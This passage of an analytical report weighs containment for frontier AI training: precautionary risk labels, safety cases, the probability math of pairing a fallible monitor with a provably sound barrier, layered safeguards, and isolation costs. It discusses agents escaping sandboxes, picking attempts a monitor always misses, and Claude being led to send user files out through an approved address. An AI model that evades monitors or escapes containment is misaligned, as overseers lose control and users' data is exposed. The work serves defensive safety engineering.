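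The 59 simulations account for uncertain inputs, but they all use the same computer model, so they can't show whether that model is wrong. Nuclear engineers check their models against experiments on heat and cooling. AI developers have no comparable model of how a new agent will behave. They would have to add an explicit allowance for the chance that their safety argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues propose, and they would have to set it mostly by judgement. A 95% requirement can also lead developers to choose the familiar sandbox over the safer new one if the new one's chance of a flaw is just over 5%. The requirement is therefore better suited to deciding whether a design is acceptable than to choosing between two designs.

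### Safety margins and precautionary classification

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines elements of both approaches. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models that could pose large-scale risks. Signatories define tiers of risk, estimate the risk from each model, and decide whether that risk is acceptable before they put the model on the market. They also forecast when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. The forecast can be a probability distribution, and signatories must justify it with their assumptions and uncertainties, which is close to what Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted.

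The code requires caution mainly in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories must leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or safeguards work less well than expected. Developers set and justify the size of the margin themselves, so two companies could apply very different amounts of caution to similar models. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

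A margin is also hard to interpret unless the company states the limit it is measured from. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But in the 2025 company frameworks they assessed, every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several judged their risk relative to that of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

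OpenAI applies caution by overestimating a model's capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to create unprecedented new ones. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs, as High for biological and chemical risks. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It took the same approach to the reasoning version of GPT-5 the following month.

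This is similar to the yes-or-no rule in which one kind of error is worse than the other. The company only has to claim that the chance of danger is too large to ignore, not that the model is probably dangerous. The label also triggers specific safeguards, so outsiders can see what the caution leads to. But evaluators may never be able to rule out a High capability in a new model. If every new model then received the label, the label would no longer help anyone decide which model needed the most attention.

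Classifying a model as higher-risk as a precaution can delay work and require more computing power. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company applied its strictest controls because of that possibility. A significant number of training and testing jobs remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, and monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work, which suggests that the precautions had delayed some of that work too.

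While its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI also carried out smaller runs and tests to assess how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. A pause is easier to justify when it produces evidence that could support ending it.

A later OpenAI proposal, reported on December 1, 2026, would have companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore underestimate the capabilities of a model that reasons well, and regulators would need a margin or additional tests to compensate.

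### Safety cases for training

A developer can also be cautious in how it assigns the burden of proof. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

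Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: the model is unable to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. For the example laboratory, 300 clean runs would be one piece of evidence, but the laboratory would still have to explain why they are relevant to the new agent. If it couldn't, the run would not go ahead, so nobody would need to overestimate the risk to stop it.

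In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

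The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should use versions of the model from the current training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, and should keep records that nobody can alter. These attacks would help with the problem of past runs not resembling future ones, because the attacker would be nearly the same model that the sandbox has to contain. The guidelines don't cover using the model inside the company or releasing it.

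Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This partly corrects the motive to underestimate the risk, although all of these people work for the company that wants the model.

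By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development. The company also said it now believed frontier training should happen without live internet access, a precaution it can take without estimating the remaining risk.

A safety case is an argument, so it may be flawed in the way Ord and colleagues describe. OpenAI addresses this in its guidelines by asking for dissenting views, "pre-mortems" in which people imagine that the run has gone badly and try to explain why, and a check on whether the list of remaining risks is complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but worries about relying on lists of known dangers. He doubts that following every item would amount to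 a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Mowshowitz also wants developers to count any forbidden attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Blocked attempts should be more common than breaches, so counting them would give developers more evidence to estimate the remaining risk and less reason to overestimate it.

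## One strong barrier or several weaker ones

A laboratory that has estimated the remaining risk still has to decide how to reduce it with a fixed number of engineers and weeks. It could put all its effort into one barrier, divide it among several safeguards, or build one barrier simple enough to allow proofs about its behavior and back it up with a safeguard that takes less work. Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems have worked out how much protection this last arrangement provides.

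### A safeguard that may be perfect

Sizewell B, a nuclear power plant in England, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults. Instead, the system was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an engineer might plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

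Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine a failure rate for one safeguard with a probability of perfection for the other. They call a safeguard "perfect" if it will never fail in the way that matters, however long people use it, and "possibly perfect" if its perfection is credible but uncertain.

In the laboratory, the fallible safeguard could be the monitor, and the possibly perfect one could be a small barrier of the kind that containment verification aims for. Each escape attempt is a demand. Let *m* be the probability that the monitor misses a randomly selected attempt, and *b* the probability that the barrier is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible attempt would get through it. Suppose too that staff stop every attempt the monitor detects. The argument then has three steps:

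1. Harm requires the monitor to miss the attempt and the barrier to be imperfect. If either condition is false, one of the two safeguards works.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect barrier, which is that it fails every time the monitor does. The probability that both safeguards fail is then at most the probability that the monitor misses the attempt and the barrier is imperfect.
3. Whether the barrier is imperfect is a fact about the barrier, and it is the same for every attempt. If engineers know *m*, learning that the barrier has a flaw somewhere tells them nothing more about whether the monitor will miss this particular attempt. They can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

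P(both fail) ≤ *m* × *b*

If *m* and *b* are both 0.01, the two safeguards fail together on at most one attempt in 10,000.

This looks like the product rule, but it doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently. With two ordinary safeguards, engineers would have to add a term for how much the attempts that are hard for one to stop are also hard for the other, which they can seldom measure. Here, the second step already allows for an imperfect barrier failing on exactly the attempts that the monitor misses. The result may therefore be much too high, since a barrier with one obscure flaw would still stop most attempts.

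Littlewood and Rushby chose the word "perfect" over "correct" because a program can be correct according to a specification that is wrong. The laboratory's value for *b* therefore has to cover every way the barrier could fail, including a faulty processor or a forgotten channel, not just a mistake in the proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for suitable software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. For a barrier around a capable agent, even one in 100 may be too low.

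### Mistakes that defeat both

The people assessing the safeguards can only estimate *m* and *b*, and a reason to doubt one estimate can also be a reason to doubt the other. Suppose the monitor fails a test because its designer misunderstood what counts as outside access. If the barrier's designer worked from the same document, the assessors should have less confidence in the barrier too.

Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a separate probability *c*, that a shared mistake defeats both safeguards. In that case they assume that harm is certain. The limit becomes

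P(both fail) ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m* × *b*

If *c* is 0.001 and the other two are still 0.01, the limit is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. The shared mistake accounts for 91% of it. Making the barrier ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower the limit only to 0.00101, while halving *c* would lower it to 0.0006. The laboratory would gain more from having a second person check the list of forbidden effects than from improving the barrier further.

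There is probably a lower limit on *c*. British nuclear assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because they expect some doubt about its basic requirements to remain whatever the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for *c* in a well-designed pair of safeguards. If the fallible safeguard has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the other has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the total probability of failure is about two in 100,000, half of it from the shared mistake.

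In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) tried to avoid using *c* by asking assessors only for their confidence in each safeguard separately. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that *m* is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *b* is too. Multiplying the two limits gives a joint failure probability below one in 100 million. Adding the 5% and 10% doubts gives at most 15% doubt, so the assessors can be at least 85% confident in that result.

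But their average estimate of that probability could still be as high as 5%, because if the claim about the monitor is wrong, the claim about the barrier may be wrong too, and the assessors have not ruled out both safeguards being useless. If they were also certain that *m* could not exceed one in 1,000 and *b* could not exceed one in ten, the same method would put the average below six in a million. The laboratory therefore gains more from ruling out very bad cases than from making its best claim more impressive.

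Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic failure estimates for two safeguards, hoping that the pessimism will make up for any link between their doubts about each. Littlewood and Povyakalo proved that this works if the assessor raises each average estimate by one standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the assessor is. If both averages and both standard deviations are 0.01, the cautious product is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. This is four times the simple product, a far smaller correction than assuming that both safeguards always fail together.

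### When the agent chooses the attempts

The limit *m* × *b* applies to a randomly chosen attempt, but an agent doesn't choose its attempts at random. If it finds one that the monitor always misses, *m* is effectively 1 for that attempt, and the limit rises from one in 10,000 to *b*, or one in 100.

The limit rises no further, though, because an agent cannot find a flaw in a barrier that has none. This is the main advantage of a possibly perfect barrier over a reliable but imperfect one. An agent that could keep trying undetected would eventually get past two safeguards that each stop 99% of attempts, but its chance of ever getting past the possibly perfect barrier would be at most 1%, plus the laboratory's allowance for shared mistakes.

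The same difference appears over many ordinary runs. Suppose the laboratory does 1,000 runs, each with one random attempt. If every run had a separate one in 10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful run would be about 9.5%. With the monitor and the possibly perfect barrier, the chance of harm in a single run is also at most one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one harmful run in 1,000 is at most about 1%. This is because there is a 99% chance that the barrier is perfect and nothing gets through. If it is flawed, the flaw is present in every run, and the laboratory might have about ten harmful runs.

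A single breach therefore shows that the barrier was never perfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that if final testing reveals a failure, engineers must replace the whole safeguard rather than repair it and repeat the claim. No one had made such a claim about OpenAI's rebuilt software service, but it let agents out again within days of a repair, which shows why a repair alone should not restore confidence.

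Probabilities are still useful when attacks are deliberate, because the owner of a system remains uncertain about what attackers will try and when they will succeed, as Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. The pattern changes after the first success, since attackers may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. In the laboratory, a monitor behind a proved barrier should therefore look for what the proof leaves out, such as unexpected network traffic or a changed configuration, before rechecking actions that the barrier already controls.

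### Dividing twelve units of effort

Suppose a laboratory has 12 units of effort to divide among safeguards, and a safeguard built with *x* units fails with probability 1/(1 + *x*). A single barrier built with all 12 units would fail with probability 1/13, or about 0.077. Three safeguards built with four units each would fail with probability 1/5 each, and if their failures were independent, all three would fail with probability 1/125, or 0.008.

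Under this formula, effort has strongly diminishing returns. The first four units cut a safeguard's failure probability from 100% to 20%, and the next eight cut it only to 7.7%. Dividing the effort is therefore bound to look good, and if the safeguards stayed independent, the laboratory should keep dividing its effort among more and more safeguards.

In practice, each extra safeguard adds connections, permissions and settings that can go wrong. For each safeguard after the first, the last column of the table includes an assumed 1% chance of a fault that defeats all the safeguards.

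| Safeguards | Effort on each | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 1% added each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

Three safeguards are now the best choice, and two are almost as good. If the layered design created a larger shared hazard of 0.08, the three safeguards would fail together with probability 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.008, or about 0.087. The single barrier would then be slightly safer. The two designs are equally safe at a shared hazard of about 0.07.

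Effort on a proof adds safety differently, because half a proof guarantees very little. Suppose the laboratory uses ten of its twelve units to build a barrier with a 1% chance of being imperfect, and the other two to build a monitor that misses a third of attempts. Both fail on at most 0.33% of random attempts, even if their failures aren't independent. That is less than half the 0.8% for three independent safeguards. But if the proof turned out to need 13 units, the laboratory would use its whole budget and still have an unfinished proof. An engineer who doesn't know how long the proof will take should probably build a basic monitor first.

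Software engineers have argued about a similar choice for decades. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha concluded in 2001 that with limited development time, one reliable program is almost always a better investment than three programs that vote, because even a small probability of shared faults removes much of the expected benefit. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* concludes instead that several diverse versions are significantly better than one good version and worth the cost in the long run, especially when failure is expensive.

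*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in the known experiments, systems of diverse programs were more reliable on average than single programs. A laboratory can't infer from that average how much its own second safeguard will help. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues) treats diversity as a precaution for developers who cannot be sure how good any one program will be. If one project in ten produced a bad barrier without anyone noticing, and projects went wrong independently, adding a second barrier would reduce the chance of having only bad barriers from 10% to 1%.

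### Where layers are a poor investment

Layers work best against attackers who find each one difficult. If a system had ten independent safeguards, a weak agent that got past each one 10% of the time would have almost no chance of getting past all ten. A much stronger agent that got past each one 90% of the time would get past all ten about 35% of the time. A single barrier that stopped the stronger agent 95% of the time would be far more effective against it. If the ten safeguards shared weaknesses, the stronger agent would get past all ten even more often.

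A very small team has another reason to concentrate on one barrier, because a lone engineer who works on four safeguards may finish none of them properly. A larger team soon runs out of useful work on a single barrier. Its members also have different skills, and someone who is good at monitoring networks may have little to contribute to a mathematical proof. A larger team therefore loses less by dividing its work than in the budget example.

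Sometimes one safeguard gives much more protection for the effort than the rest. If an agent can do its task without any network connection, removing the connection may take less work and be more effective than adding three systems to watch it. A short argument for one barrier is also easier to check than a long argument about how six safeguards interact. People may also build many small safeguards because the central problem looks too hard, and then mistake them for progress on it.

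### How an extra safeguard can cause harm

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. Adding safety devices adds parts and unforeseen interactions.

The rule that connects an independent safeguard to the others can stop it from working, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft relied on whichever one it rated as healthier. That computer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and generated its own warning, but another computer discarded this warning unless both fuel computers had failed.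 Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

False alarms can themselves be dangerous. In May 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor wrongly flagged one of the aircraft's data connections as failed. The sensors had correctly shown the aircraft rolling faster than the monitor's designers thought plausible. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while, even though the monitor had worked as specified. Any safeguard that can automatically stop a run carries a similar risk, for example if it cuts off the records that staff need to trace a breach.

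False alarms can also outnumber real ones even when few harmless actions trigger them. According to Anthropic, the system that reviews actions in Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of commands that go beyond what the user wanted. If one command in 1,000 went beyond what the user wanted, about five in six blocks would be false alarms, and a tired operator might start to assume that every block was a false alarm.

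Redundancy can reduce one risk while increasing another. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied an electric motor whose controller communicates through three encrypted channels and follows the majority. An attacker has to break two channels to send false commands but only one to read the data. If each channel has an independent 10% chance of being broken, using three channels instead of one lowers the chance of false commands from 10% to 2.8% but raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 27%. A laboratory that gave three separate monitors full copies of an agent's secrets would face the same problem.

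### Whether more guards mean less security

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American nuclear sites came under pressure to add guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could backfire in three ways, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

In a common-mode error, the additional part can defeat the whole system. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives two of Sagan's examples. Adding two engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but it doubles the number that could explode and bring the aircraft down. Adding bodyguards makes it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator. In social shirking, people, unlike machines, make less effort because they expect others to do the job. In overcompensation, people who feel safer take more risks.

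Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which gives the following results.

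| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the team useless. Under the mildest assumption, adding more guards keeps helping. Bunn found no public data that could show which is right, but he thought it implausible that a team of six would be useless, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He also gave reasons why each guard might become more effective in a larger team. For example, guards who think they have a chance of winning are less likely to run away, and a larger team can require two people for any critical task, so that a traitor cannot act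 alone.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error could make the simulated system less secure as it gained guards, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the common-mode error. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that the effects follow from Sagan's assumptions, but the assumptions still need evidence.

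Bunn suggested getting that evidence from exercises in which mock attackers test real guard forces. A laboratory could run a similar test more easily by staging breaches with one, two and three people reviewing the same alerts, and recording how often anybody responded. If the second reviewer hardly improved the result, making one named person responsible for each alert might work better than adding a third.

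### What isolation costs

The most obvious disadvantage of a strong barrier is that it limits what the agent can do. When Claude runs code on Anthropic's website, it works in a temporary sandbox on the company's servers and cannot reach the user's files. Anthropic says this keeps the possible damage very small, but it also makes the system less useful, because no workspace remains after the session.

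Users and developers then press for exceptions. Anthropic moved part of Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine because any failure during startup made the product unusable. From outside, the agent could keep responding and help the user fix the problem. The company also moved out some locally installed tools, because updates to the virtual machine broke them and some had to work with databases on the user's computer. Anthropic says the first change had little effect on security because the code the agent writes still runs inside. It now relies on administrators to decide which tools to allow. Each decision was reasonable, but a laboratory that made several of them could end up with a barrier quite different from the one it had analysed.

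Isolation also blocked a safeguard because customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve records of that activity, but only afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. In the budget example, this would count as a drawback of combining the two safeguards, because strengthening the barrier weakened the monitor. A laboratory can partly avoid this by designing the monitor and the barrier together, for example by recording the agent's actions as they leave the virtual machine.

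Anthropic's experience also bears on who should build the barrier, because the widely used isolation software in its products held up while a component it had written itself failed. That component let Cowork contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outsider showed that Claude could be led to send a user's files to somebody else's account there. The design relied on the false assumption that data sent to an approved address would stay with the right customer. Anthropic then blocked requests from Cowork to its service unless they carried the session's own credentials.

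The company concludes that developers should be wary of custom components and prefer software that has survived years of attack. This advice is a problem for anyone who wants to build a small new barrier and prove it correct. A proof can partly make up for a lack of experience, since it covers attacks that nobody has tried. But a proof that Cowork contacted only approved addresses would have remained valid during this leak, so the component could have been, in Littlewood and Rushby's terms, correct but still imperfect.

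### Approval fatigue

The alternative to a strict barrier is often to ask a person for approval. Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, meaning that users paid less attention as requests accumulated.

Human approval is a weak safeguard because users' attention declines, and a harmful request may arrive after hundreds of harmless ones. The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seemed to be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step, which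 becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

Anthropic responded with a sandbox that lets the agent change files within its workspace but blocks network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84% because the sandbox handled many of the risks that users had been asked to judge. The stronger barrier may also have strengthened human review by leaving users more attention for the remaining requests.

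Whether it did depends on how carefully users read the remaining 16, which Anthropic does not report. Users might also trust the sandbox and approve everything, as Sagan's idea of overcompensation would suggest. Anthropic also offers a more tightly isolated setup in which Claude Code can run without an operator approving each action. This replaces operator approval with stronger isolation, so a laboratory that did the same should not include operator approval when it multiplies failure rates. A laboratory that keeps the operator could occasionally insert a staged harmful request among the real ones and measure how often the operator approves it.
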